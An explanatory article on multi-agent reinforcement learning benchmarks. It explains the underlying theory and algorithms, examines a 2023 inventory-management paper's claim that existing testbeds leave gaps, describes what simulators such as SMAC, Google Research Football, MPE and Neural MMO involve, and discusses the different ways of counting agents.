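# What multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks test: number of agents, type of interaction, outside conditions and customisation

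## What a multi-agent benchmark is, and the claim that existing ones leave gaps

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it for video games, simulated football, warehouse robots and stock control. Most of the work happens in simulators, and researchers compare learning algorithms on a fairly small set of them. In 2023 a group based largely at Microsoft Research Asia argued that the popular simulators left out important kinds of difficulty, and published an inventory simulator, MABIM, to supply them.

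### Learning alone and learning together

In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Then it does so again. Nobody shows it the right action; it has to find a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into what it does next, that collects as much reward as possible over time. One family of methods learns values. Q-learning, the best-known member, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

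Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the action's value and its old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. In both families, a neural network usually replaces a table.

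When there are several agents, the outcome depends on the joint action, which is the combination of what all agents do at one time step. The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five moves, two agents have 25 joint actions and 27 agents have about 7 × 10¹⁸. Each agent also tends to see only part of the scene, so it may need to remember earlier observations to act well.

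An agent can run ordinary Q-learning and treat the other agents as part of its environment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) points out that this would reduce to a single-agent problem if the other agents kept their policies fixed. But they are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing. Single-agent Q-learning is proven to converge under mild conditions, but *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan et al., 2018) notes that independent Q-learners lose that guarantee even with unlimited exploration. Even correct action values may not be enough. Suppose two agents do well if both go left or both go right, and badly otherwise. Each agent's values for left and right are equal, and if each breaks the tie with a coin toss, they fail half the time.

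### The standard model of a team

Researchers usually write down a cooperative problem of this kind as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's notation it is the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of n agents, and S the set of states the environment can be in, with a probability distribution over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One choice from every agent makes up the joint action **a**.
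- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** moves the environment from state s to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward the team receives for taking **a** in s.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and O(**a**, s′, **o**) is the probability that the agents between them receive the observations **o** when **a** has led to s′.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends, and γ is the discount factor. Most work needs only one of these two.

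A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. Finding the best set is very hard. If each agent has two actions and two possible observations, then over a horizon of three steps it can face seven observation histories, which gives it 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and gives a pair of agents 16,384 joint policies. With a horizon of five steps, the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies, too many for any practical algorithm to search exhaustively.

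The reward R has no agent index, so a Dec-POMDP describes only teams whose members all receive the same reward. It cannot represent rivals, or partners who are rewarded separately. The stochastic game is a more general model. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning environments, defines it with a separate reward function Rᵢ for each agent. The difference matters for MABIM because, in the published experiments, each agent earns the profit on its own product in its own warehouse.

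### Five algorithms that recur in the comparisons

Most algorithms that researchers run on these simulators use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, and even the true state of the environment. After training, each agent acts using only its own history.

Three of the five learn a value for the team and split it into a value for each agent. VDN (value decomposition networks) makes the team value the sum of the individual ones, so each agent can pick its best action on its own. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, provided that raising any agent's value never lowers the team's. This constraint keeps the individual choices consistent with the best joint choice, but Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot exactly represent problems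 in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. QTRAN drops the constraint and lets the individual values add up to a transformed version of the team value, with extra terms in the training objective to keep the individual and joint choices in agreement. *QTRAN* (2019) reports that, in a matrix game with two players and three actions each, agents trained this way found the best joint action from their own values.

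The remaining two, MAPPO and IPPO, extend PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) distinguish them by the information used to estimate value. MAPPO uses shared, centralised information during training, while IPPO uses only the agent's local view. The "independent" in IPPO can mislead, because standard implementations use parameter sharing, meaning that all agents train and use the same network. Amato therefore counts these implementations as a form of centralised training.

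The performance gap between the multi-agent algorithms MAPPO and QMIX depends heavily on the task. On a StarCraft map with three marines a side, Yu and colleagues report median win rates of 100% for MAPPO and 96.9% for QMIX. On a map where six units face eight, the rates are 88.3% and 9.4%. In a Google Research Football drill with three attackers against one defender, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. Someone who tested only on the first map would conclude that the choice of algorithm hardly mattered.

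### Environment, task and benchmark

Papers often use one name for three different things. An *environment*, or testbed, is the simulator in which agents act, with its rules, observations and rewards. A *task* is one specific configuration of an environment, such as the three-marine battle or an eight-by-eight grid with two agents and three items to collect. The overview *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* also uses the word this way. A *benchmark* is an environment together with a fixed set of tasks, a score and rules for running the comparison.

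The evaluation rules are easy to overlook. For each StarCraft map, Yu and colleagues played 32 evaluation games after every training iteration, took the median win rate of the last ten evaluations, and then took the median of those results over six seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run). Another team could use the same simulator and map but report its best single run, and the two results would not be comparable.

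Jin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications*, criticise earlier reviews for paying less attention to environments than to algorithms. They argue that environments deserve equal study because environments influence and constrain what agents learn.

### The 2023 comparison

The claim that existing benchmarks leave gaps comes from *A Versatile Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Inventory Management* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its simulator, MABIM (Multi-Agent Benchmark for Inventory Management), models products moving from a factory through a chain of warehouses to customers. Each product in each warehouse is an agent that decides how much to reorder. MABIM includes 51 ready-made tasks, and the score is profit, averaged over products and warehouses and summed over time.

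To compare it with earlier testbeds, Yang and colleagues tabulated four properties of eight testbeds. The first is the maximum number of agents. The second is whether the agents only cooperate or both cooperate and compete. The third, "contexts", refers to changing conditions, such as customer demand, that affect the agents but that their actions do not affect. The fourth, "flexibility", is how far users can customise the simulator. The table below reproduces their entries and adds a short description of what the agents control. SMAC is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and MPE is the Multi-Agent Particle Environment.

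| Testbed | What the agents control | Maximum agents | Interaction | Contexts | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Units in StarCraft II battles | 27 | Cooperative | – | – |
| Google Research Football | Football players | 11 | Cooperative | – | – |
| GoBigger | Balls that grow by eating smaller ones | 24 | Cooperative and competitive | – | ✓ |
| MPE | Particles moving on a plane | 40 | Cooperative and competitive | – | – |
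| MA-MuJoCo | Parts of a simulated robot's body | 6 | Cooperative | – | – |
| Neural MMO | Characters in an online-game world | 1,024 | Cooperative and competitive | – | ✓ |
| ManiSkill | Robot arms handling objects | 2 | Cooperative | – | ✓ |
| MABIM | Reorders of one product in one warehouse | 2,000 | Cooperative and competitive | ✓ | ✓ |

They conclude from this that earlier benchmarks cannot easily support thousands of agents, dynamic contexts and flexibility "in a single framework", which may make evaluations of algorithms less precise and less widely applicable.

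The claim depends mostly on the last phrase of the quotation. In the table, three earlier testbeds are flexible, three mix cooperation with competition, and one has more than a thousand agents, but none has every feature. Neural MMO comes closest, matching MABIM on interaction and flexibility with about half as many agents. Only in the contexts column is MABIM the sole testbed with a tick, so the claim rests largely on that entry. If Neural MMO, or any other large and flexible simulator, also turned out to have changing outside conditions, the remaining difference would be two thousand agents versus one thousand.

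There are practical and scientific reasons to test scale and changing conditions in the same simulator rather than in separate ones. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a newer battle simulator, describes the burden of maintaining several incompatible environments just to test one algorithm under different conditions. Separate simulators also make results harder to explain. If an algorithm does well in StarCraft and badly in a market simulation, the two differ in too many ways to tell why. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a small family of tasks that varies one factor and keeps the rest fixed can reveal more than a large, miscellaneous collection.

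MABIM's own experiments follow roughly that pattern. Yang and colleagues start from a standard task with 200 products and one warehouse, then raise the number of products, lengthen the chain of warehouses, shrink the storage space or disturb the demand, each in a separate set of runs. This makes good use of a common base, but the reported results do not show how IPPO and QTRAN, the two learning algorithms tested, cope with thousands of agents and disturbed demand together, even though the table lists MABIM as combining such difficulties.

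The table calls for some caution because Yang and colleagues chose its columns while presenting their own benchmark, MABIM. This is normal practice, and other developers' choices give different results. *CAMAR* (2025), which introduces a simulator for routing many agents, has a comparison table with columns for continuous actions, graphics-card acceleration, more than 500 agents, partial observability and speed. MABIM might not do well on that table, since Yang and colleagues leave testing under partial observability, by hiding some product features from the agents, to future work. It also becomes easier to claim that no rival has every listed property as more properties are added. A smaller flaw is that the Neural MMO row cites a general survey of collective intelligence instead of the paper that introduced Neural MMO.

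Even so, the claim has some outside support. Hu and colleagues, who reviewed the field and had no simulator to promote, also find that many benchmarks consist of static tasks with limited configurability. Their agent counts for several of the same testbeds differ from those above, however. *TABX*, published three years after MABIM, also describes existing scenarios as fixed and static. But all four columns describe only what a simulator can be set up to do. They do not show whether a property changes how algorithms perform, and they leave out the scoring rules that turn a simulator into a benchmark. The entries need checking column by column, starting with what agents have to do in each simulator.

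## What the main testbeds simulate

The simulators in the 2023 comparison share a basic loop of observing, acting and collecting reward, but differ in almost everything else. One difference missing from the table is that many of the characters in these simulators are not agents, because they follow hand-written scripts instead of learning. Agents that play against or alongside scripted characters face a different problem from agents surrounded by other learners.

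### SMAC: skirmishes in StarCraft II

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) simulates 14 small battles in StarCraft II. It leaves out the parts of a normal game in which a player gathers resources, constructs buildings and raises an army. Each unit on one side is an agent with its own observations. The game's built-in scripted AI, which does not learn, controls the other side.

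In one battle, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which must come close to strike. The stalkers lose if they stand and fight. To win, they must keep retreating so that the zealots give chase, and shoot in between, for at least 100 time steps. Players call this kiting. In another battle, six zealots face 24 zerglings and survive only if they block a narrow passage together, so that the enemy cannot surround them. *SMACv2* (2022), which presents a revised version of the benchmark, cites both as examples of "micro-trick" scenarios, which call for one specific strategy. Most other battles are either symmetric, with identical armies, or asymmetric, with extra units for the enemy. A few are neither, such as the one in which two stalkers attack a single defensive structure. Two more ordinary skills matter on most maps: concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, and not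 wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die anyway. A simple script by Samvelyan and colleagues that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy performed fairly poorly across the suite, so concentrating fire is not enough by itself.

Each agent sees a circle of radius nine around its unit. For every unit inside the circle, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield strength and type. It also receives the last actions of visible teammates, and the height and walkability of the ground at eight points around it. The agent cannot tell whether a missing teammate is dead or outside the circle, because the observation omits both. Only the training algorithm has access to the positions of all units on the map.

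In SMAC, an agent can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of six. Healing units choose a teammate to heal instead of an enemy to attack. Because agents can see further than they can shoot, they have to learn to approach before firing. The number of actions grows with the number of enemies, from seven with one enemy to 70 with 64 zerglings. In the original game, idle units automatically return fire. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this for the agents, which have to learn to fire back, but left it on for the enemy's units.

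A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. By default, the team earns reward for damage and kills, with a bonus for winning. A sparser option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Researchers report the win rate, which can differ greatly from the reward. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the map where 27 marines face 30, random agents earn a return of about 10 out of a possible 20, because almost all of the reward on that map is for damage and kills.

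The scripted enemy is also fairly simple. According to Rutherford and colleagues, its units move to a fixed location, attack whatever they meet on the way, and often fail to chase opponents that run away.

### Google Research Football: drills and full matches

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) adapts an open-source football video game for reinforcement learning. A full match has eleven players a side and lasts 3,000 time steps, or five minutes at ten steps per second. The usual rules apply, including offside, cards, corners and penalties. Players differ in speed and accuracy, and get tired.

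A player chooses from 19 actions. Eight are directions to run in, and most of the others are passes, shots, tackles, dribbling and sprinting. Running and sprinting continue until the agent stops them. The observation can take one of three formats: the picture on the screen, a set of four grids that mark the two teams, the ball and the active player, or a list of 115 numbers for positions, ball direction and similar facts. All three cover the whole pitch, at least in principle, and the picture does so by including a small map of all the players. In SMAC, by contrast, most of the battlefield can be out of sight.

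Football also differs from SMAC in that, by default, the learning algorithm controls only one player at a time. A rule-based bot moves the other ten, who run towards a loose ball and advance with the active player. To create a multi-agent problem, researchers have to let the learning algorithm control more players. Kurach and colleagues did this in a drill with three attackers, one defender and a goalkeeper. After 50 million training steps, a policy that controlled one attacker averaged a score of 0.68 out of 1, and a policy that controlled all three averaged 0.86. In an early version, agents could also switch the active player while defending, but policies learned to use this action to let the bot play for them, so Kurach and colleagues removed the action.

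A second rule-based bot controls the opposing team. Its difficulty setting ranges from 0 to 1 and changes how quickly it reacts and decides. The three standard matches differ only in this setting, which is 0.05 for easy, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard.

Full matches take a lot of computation, so the testbed also includes the Football Academy, a set of 11 drills. In the easiest, a player has to score into an empty goal from inside the penalty box. In the drill with three attackers, the middle attacker starts with the ball on the edge of the box, facing a defender. Most drills end after 400 steps, or earlier if somebody scores, the attackers lose the ball or play stops. The corner-kick drill continues after a loss of possession, so the defending side can score too.

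The basic reward is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. An untrained team may play for a very long time before it scores, so an alternative reward also gives credit for progress towards the goal. It divides the opponent's half into ten zones by distance from the goal and adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each zone. When the team scores, it also receives the reward for any zones it skipped, so the first goal of an episode brings the total to 2 whether it comes from a long-range shot or a patient build-up.

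### MPE: particles on a plane

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment is a collection of small tasks set on a flat surface. Agents are discs that move, and landmarks are discs that stay still and serve as destinations or obstacles. In some tasks agents can also broadcast messages. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version, agents and landmarks usually start at random positions in a square that runs from −1 to 1, and an episode lasts 25 steps by default. Neither of the two tasks described here uses scripted behaviour.

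In Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent knows its own position and velocity, and where all the landmarks and other agents are relative to itself. At every step it moves left, right, up or down, or does nothing. The reward for agent i is

rᵢ = −½ · (sum over landmarks of the distance to the nearest agent) − ½ · (number of collisions involving agent i)

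Suppose the agents nearest to the three landmarks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 away, and two of the agents have just collided. The distances add up to 1.0, for which every agent receives −0.5. The two that collided each receive a further −0.5, for a total of −1.0. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* describes this task as fully cooperative, but a Dec-POMDP requires all agents to receive identical rewards, and with the default weights their rewards can differ. Setting the weight on collisions to zero makes the rewards identical but removes the reason to avoid a collision.

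In Speaker-Listener, one agent guides another to one of three landmarks. Only the speaker knows which landmark is the goal, but it cannot move. The listener can move and sees all three landmarks. The speaker sends a message at each step, and *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* explains that both agents receive the negative of the listener's distance from the goal as their reward. The messages have no meaning at the start of training, so the pair has to settle on a code. There are three possible messages, although Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener* lists ten messages while giving the speaker an action size of three.

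Other tasks in the collection set agents against each other. In Predator-Prey, three predators share a reward for catching a faster prey. The prey is also an agent and receives a penalty for every collision and for leaving the area.

### Neural MMO: foraging, combat and trade

Neural MMO takes its rules from massively multiplayer online games, in which many players share one persistent world. An algorithm generates its map, which is a grid of tiles. Agents can cross grass and forest but not stone or water, and lava kills them.

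The first version of *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) places each new agent somewhere along the edge of the map. An agent has to keep finding food and water to stay healthy, and it dies when its health reaches zero. It gets food by stepping onto a forest tile and water by standing next to a pool. The pools never run dry, but a forest tile runs out and then has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step, which takes 40 steps on average. Agents therefore compete for food even when they don't attack each other.

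An agent observes the tiles within a fixed distance and details of any agents on them, such as their health, food and position. At each step, it can choose a direction to move in, an attack, or both. The three styles of attack differ in range and damage. An agent can survive by foraging and avoiding fights, or it can fight others off a patch with plenty of food.

*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which agents face scripted characters as well as other learners. Weak characters run away when attacked, medium ones fight back, and the strongest hunt nearby players. Agents gain experience and armour by defeating them.

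Neural MMO has no set end. An agent's episode ends when it dies, but the world continues. In the 2019 version, a new agent could enter at each step while the population was below a cap, and agents received a reward of +1 for every step they stayed alive. The 2021 version changed the default reward to −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. With discount factor γ, an agent that lives for T steps has a return of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) under the first rule and −γᵀ under the second. The second return is the first rescaled and shifted, so both rules rank policies in the same order over complete lives.

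Early trained agents survived for less time than a scripted one that searches for nearby food and water. On the smaller of the two standard maps in 2021, a trained forager survived for 132 steps on average and the scripted one for 252. On the larger map, the trained forager averaged 356 steps and the scripted one 3,224.

In *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) moved away from survival as the single objective. They argue that such a broad goal rewards a few dominant strategies, and report that even the best entries in an earlier competition had not learned to use all of the game's systems. Version 2.0 lets users build tasks from conditions, each of which returns a number between 0 and 1, so an agent can earn reward for partial progress. One example task requires a certain number of team members to own a full set of hat, top, bottom, weapon and ammunition. Agents get these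 items through professions such as fishing, prospecting and alchemy, by fighting, or by trading on a market open to everyone in the game world. In the standard competition, an entrant controls 8 of the 128 agents and tries to complete more tasks than the rest.

### MABIM: one product in one warehouse

In MABIM, agents decide only how much to order next, and nothing moves around a map. Inventory managers call a stocked product an SKU (stock keeping unit) and one level in a chain of warehouses an echelon.

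In the published experiments, the agent sees the product's stock, selling price, purchase cost, order and holding costs and delivery time, along with the average and spread of past demand. It also sees some totals for the whole warehouse, such as the free space and the goods in transit. It chooses how much to order as a multiple of the product's average daily demand over the previous 21 days, such as twice that average.

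Yang and colleagues divide a time step into five stages. The table shows these stages for one invented product, alone in a warehouse with 100 units of space, the amount MABIM's standard task allows per product. The warehouse starts with 80 units in stock, customers want 95, and 40 units from an earlier order are due to arrive.

| Stage | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replenish | The agent orders R units. The order becomes demand at the next level up the chain, one step later. | The agent orders R = 60 |
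| Sell | Sales are the smaller of demand and stock: S = min(D, I) | S = min(95, 80) = 80 |
| Arrive | Earlier shipments whose delivery time is up reach the warehouse: A | A = 40 |
| Receive | The warehouse accepts B = A × min(free space ÷ total arrivals, 1), rounded down | B = 40 × 20/40 = 20 |
| Update | New stock = I − S + B | 80 − 80 + 20 = 20 |

The agent's profit for the step, which is also its reward in the experiments, is

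profit = pS − cS − v(A − B) − o·[R > 0] − hI − k(D − S)

Here p is the selling price and c the purchase cost of one unit. The overflow cost v applies to each unit the warehouse turns away, and the backlog cost k to each unit customers wanted but did not get. The holding cost h applies to each unit in stock at each step. The bracket [R > 0] equals 1 if the agent placed an order and 0 if it did not, so o is a flat fee per order.

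Let the invented product sell for 10 and cost 6. In the standard task, o is 10 and h is 0.003, v is half the purchase cost, and k is a tenth of the difference between price and cost. That makes v = 3 and k = 0.4, and the profit is

800 − 480 − 60 − 10 − 0.24 − 6 = 243.76

Keeping stock costs almost nothing here. The shortage cost 66, slightly more than the 60 for the overflow, because the 15 missed sales each lost a margin of 4 on top of the small direct charge for running out. The warehouse sold everything it had and turned away half of the delivery in the same step, partly because the published rule measures free space before subtracting the day's sales.

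When a warehouse holds more than one product, the agents affect each other at the "receive" stage. If the arrivals do not fit, the rule cuts every product's delivery by the same fraction, so one agent's large order leaves less room for the other agents' goods. With more than one warehouse, the agents also affect each other at the "replenish" and "sell" stages. For example, if the lower warehouse orders 60 units and the upper one has only 35, the upper one ships 35.

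In MABIM, customers are the only actors outside the agents' control, and their demand comes from sales records for more than 2,000 real products. There is no scripted opponent. Before an episode begins, a simple ordering rule runs for a while so that the agents start with some stock. Agents cannot win or die, and none of the five stages can end an episode early.

### Four other testbeds

GoBigger resembles the online game Agar.io. Each player steers one or more balls around an arena and grows by swallowing food and smaller balls, including rivals'. A player can split a ball to attack or escape, or eject some of the ball's mass, for example to feed a teammate. Players see only the part of the arena around their own balls. The match ends after a fixed time, and the team with the greatest total size wins.

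MA-MuJoCo is an unusual multi-agent problem because all the agents control one body. Each task takes a simulated robot from the MuJoCo physics engine and divides its joints among several agents. In the copy by Rutherford and colleagues, four agents each control two joints of a four-legged "ant", and two agents share a humanoid, one controlling nine joints and the other eight. Each agent observes only its local part of the body and sets continuous forces on its joints. The agents share a reward that depends mainly on how fast the robot moves forward, and for several of the robots a fall ends the episode. There are no opponents or scripted characters.

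ManiSkill is a set of household tasks for a robot, such as opening a drawer or a cabinet door, pushing a chair and moving a bucket. The robot receives readings from its joints and a camera or depth view of the object, and sends commands to its motors. An attempt succeeds when the object reaches the required position. The test objects differ in shape from the training objects, so the robot cannot rely on one memorised movement. Pushing the chair and moving the bucket take two arms, which is presumably why ManiSkill is listed with two agents in the comparison.

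MAgent does not appear in the 2023 table, although it is an obvious candidate for a table about scale. Samvelyan and colleagues describe it as a framework for grid worlds with hundreds to millions of agents, and add that such tasks are workable only if the rules stay fairly simple. In its best-known task, two armies fight on a grid. Each soldier sees a small area around itself, moves or attacks a nearby square, and earns reward for hits and kills. Learned policies can control both armies, whereas the enemy in SMAC follows a script.

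### Which versions researchers run

One testbed name often refers to several programs with different rules. SMAC runs StarCraft II itself, which is slow and takes a lot of memory. Rutherford and colleagues measured SMAC at 83 steps per second in a battle with five units a side. They wrote a substitute called SMAX in JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once on a graphics card. In the same battle, one copy of SMAX ran at 540 steps per second, and 10,000 copies together ran at 2.7 million.

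SMAX approximates SMAC, and win rates in the two are not directly comparable. Rutherford and colleagues list eight of SMAC's 14 battles, plus three with random teams in the style of SMACv2. They left out three unit types with special abilities, which rules out four of the six missing battles. Units are discs that do not heal over time, and some have extra health in place of shields. Half of the reward is always for damage and half for winning, so random fighting no longer earns most of the available reward on large maps. The two armies can also destroy each other at the same instant, and then neither receives any reward.

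The biggest change is to the enemy, which in SMAX follows a new script that searches for opponents and pursues them using only what its own units can see. When the two sides are evenly matched, agents that copied the script exactly would win about half of the decided battles, so a lower win rate means that the trained agents have failed to learn something they could have learned.

MPE has moved twice. OpenAI published the original code and has since archived it, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. The tasks then became part of PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, and many papers cite that version. PettingZoo no longer includes them. Farama Foundation's *MPE (moved to MPE2)* warns that the old import now produces an error and directs users to a separate package, MPE2, which keeps the same task names. MPE2 is actively maintained, and Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*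 (2026) list version 1.0.0 in April 2026 and version 1.1.1 in September.

These moves affect results as well as installation. OpenAI's version used continuous actions by default, and MPE2 uses discrete ones. The September release also corrected the rewards in one task, Collect Treasure, so scores from before and after it may not match. Rutherford and colleagues' JAX version of MPE follows the PettingZoo rules exactly but runs at a different speed. On Simple Spread, the original runs at 83,000 steps per second, while the JAX version reaches 40 million with 10,000 copies of the task but only 5,500 with one.

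Neural MMO 2.0 is a complete rewrite and runs about three times as fast as earlier versions. Its developers promised in 2023 to keep supporting it. MABrax, the JAX counterpart of MA-MuJoCo, uses a different physics engine and includes five robots. Papers that report results on "SMAC", "MPE" or "MuJoCo" therefore need to name the package and version so that readers can compare the results with those in other papers.

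## How to count the agents in a benchmark

The maximum number of agents looks like the easiest column of the 2023 comparison to check, because it only takes counting. Published tables disagree about it all the same. Yang and colleagues list GoBigger with 24 agents. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review that also circulates as *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list it with more than 100. For MPE the order reverses, with 40 agents in the 2023 table and two to six in the review. Much of the disagreement arises because "number of agents" can mean at least four things:

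- *Capacity* is the largest number of agents the software can run.
- *Task size* is the number of decision-makers in one particular task, whether they learn or follow a script.
- *Controlled agents* are the ones whose actions come from the algorithm under test.
- *Learned policies* are the separately trained networks that produce those actions.

A full match in Google Research Football has a task size of 22 but, by default, only one controlled agent. Researchers can let the learning algorithm control more players, but usually not all. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023), which selects a suite of multi-agent football tasks, always leaves the goalkeeper to the built-in AI because goalkeepers have a different set of actions. A team of eleven therefore has ten controlled agents. If the ten use parameter sharing, there is only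 one learned policy, and adding a player adds training data but not another policy. The players can still behave differently because each sees the match from its own position.

The count also depends on which decisions the designer assigns to separate agents. Suarez and colleagues (2021) listed StarCraft II as "1v1" in their comparison of environments, because one player commands a whole army in the full game. SMAC runs on the same game but makes each allied unit an agent, for up to 27 agents. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces SMAC's scripted enemy with a second learning algorithm. The same battle between two teams of three marines therefore has three agents in SMAC, but six learning agents and two separate models in *StarCraft+*.

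### Tracing the published figures

The table sets the two sources side by side for the six testbeds where the figures are most informative.

| Testbed | Yang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | What the figures seem to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 27 | 2–27 | Agents in the standard battles |
| Google Research Football | 11 | 2–22 | One team; both teams |
| MPE | 40 | 2–6 | Unclear; agents in the standard tasks |
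| GoBigger | 24 | Over 100 | Players in the largest ready-made game; unclear |
| Neural MMO | 1,024 | Over 100 | Capacity; a band that includes the usual task size |
| MABIM | 2,000 | Over 100 | Products in the largest task; a band |

The football figures are the simplest to reconcile. Kurach and colleagues describe controlling several players from one team at once, which gives up to 11 agents, although their own multi-agent experiments used at most three. A count of 22 requires learned policies on both sides, which does happen. In *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chen, Suarez and colleagues (2023) cite Google Research Football as an example of a competition in which entrants' teams play each other.

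For GoBigger, the 24 comes from the software. According to its documentation, the standard game has four teams of three players, and the largest ready-made game has six teams of four. Users can change the settings, so a larger game may well be possible, but no ready-made game comes near 100. In the project's README, which ecosyste.ms' *Go-Bigger* reproduces, an "agent" controls a whole team, so the standard game would have four agents. The sample code, however, submits one action per player, which makes each player an agent in the usual sense and gives 12. Counting balls would give a higher number, since a player who swallows a thorn ball bursts into ten pieces by default, but those pieces still follow one player's decisions.

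The figure of 40 for MPE is harder to trace. Yang and colleagues do not explain it where they present the table, and the paper they cite there is about how agents develop a language. The review's range fits the standard tasks better, since Speaker-Listener has two agents, Simple Spread three and Predator-Prey four. Neither figure is a fixed maximum, because, as *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) points out, users can build their own environments with MPE's programming interface. Someone may well have run 40 agents, but that number would describe one experiment and would not be directly comparable with the 27 agents in a standard SMAC battle.

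The "over 100" band causes a different problem because it is so wide. It also includes MAgent, which can hold one million agents according to Suarez and colleagues. The example battle in *MAgent* (2017) has two armies of hundreds of agents each. Even within MAgent, capacity and the size of a typical demonstration differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Neural MMO: 1,024, 128, eight or one

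In Neural MMO, the four counts can differ widely. Its 2021 version supports 1 to 1,024 agents, so the 1,024 in the 2023 table is correct as a capacity, although the table cites Ha and Tang's general survey for it.

Suarez and colleagues provide two standard configurations, which cap the population at 256 on the smaller map and 1,024 on the larger one. Most of their experiments used no more than 128 agents, and they say that many research questions do not need the full scale. Their trained agents act separately but share one set of weights, so a run at the maximum size has up to 1,024 controlled agents and one learned policy. In the first Neural MMO paper, from 2019, Suarez and colleagues varied the number of agents and the number of species separately, with agents of the same species sharing a network.

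The competitions use a smaller world. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2022 competition at the IJCAI conference put 128 agents on a map in 16 teams of eight. In the main track, each entrant controlled one team and faced 120 other agents, whose policies were fixed for the match and unknown to the entrant. Suárez and colleagues give the number of other agents as 118 for the 2023 competition, but the team and population sizes are the same, so it should be 120. The review also gives different figures for Neural MMO, with "over 100" in its table of benchmarks and 16 to 128 in a chart caption.

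Even eight agents per team may be too many, because the organisers pooled the eight teammates' observations and let a single policy use them all. Their strongest built-in opponent was one network that took in all eight observations and produced all eight actions. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent has to choose its actions from its own history alone, so this opponent is closer to a single agent with an eight-part action than to a team of eight. In a weaker built-in opponent, each teammate acted only on its own observations. A team in the same kind of environment can therefore have eight agents or arguably one, depending on the policy that controls it. Liu and colleagues, who pooled observations in the same way for the next competition, acknowledge that within a team this departs from the strict definition of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

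The number of controlled agents can also differ between training and testing. The organisers trained their strongest opponent against 15 copies of itself, so one policy chose the actions of all 128 agents during training. An entrant who trained a policy the same way would control 128 agents in training and eight in a match.

### MABIM: products times warehouses

In MABIM, each product in each warehouse is an agent, so a task with N products and M warehouses has N × M agents. The 2,000 in the 2023 table is the number of products in the largest tasks, which equals the number of agents only when there is one warehouse. MABIM's ready-made tasks include one with 2,000 products and three warehouses, which has 6,000 agents by Yang and colleagues' definition, three times the number in their table.

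The lower figure, 2,000, is the largest number of agents in a reported run. The paper's scaling experiments used one warehouse with up to 2,000 products, and its experiments with two and three warehouses used 200 products, which gives 400 and 600 agents. The paper reports no learning results for the 6,000-agent task, but 6,000 is the number to compare with Neural MMO's 1,024 if the comparison is about capacity.

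In some of the three-warehouse runs, the learning algorithm controlled only the warehouse furthest from the customers, and a traditional ordering rule ran the other two. The task still had 600 ordering decisions at every step, but the algorithm under test made only 200 of them. Yang and colleagues' list of training settings has no entry for parameter sharing, so it does not show whether the 2,000-product run trained one network or 2,000.

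### Many loose links or a few tight ones

Two tasks with the same number of agents can differ greatly in how much the agents depend on each other. In MABIM with one warehouse, for example, the products interact only through storage space. If everything that arrives fits, no agent's order affects another agent's profit. The best joint action is then each agent's own best action, so a task with 2,000 agents can be solved as 2,000 separate single-agent problems, without searching through the joint actions.

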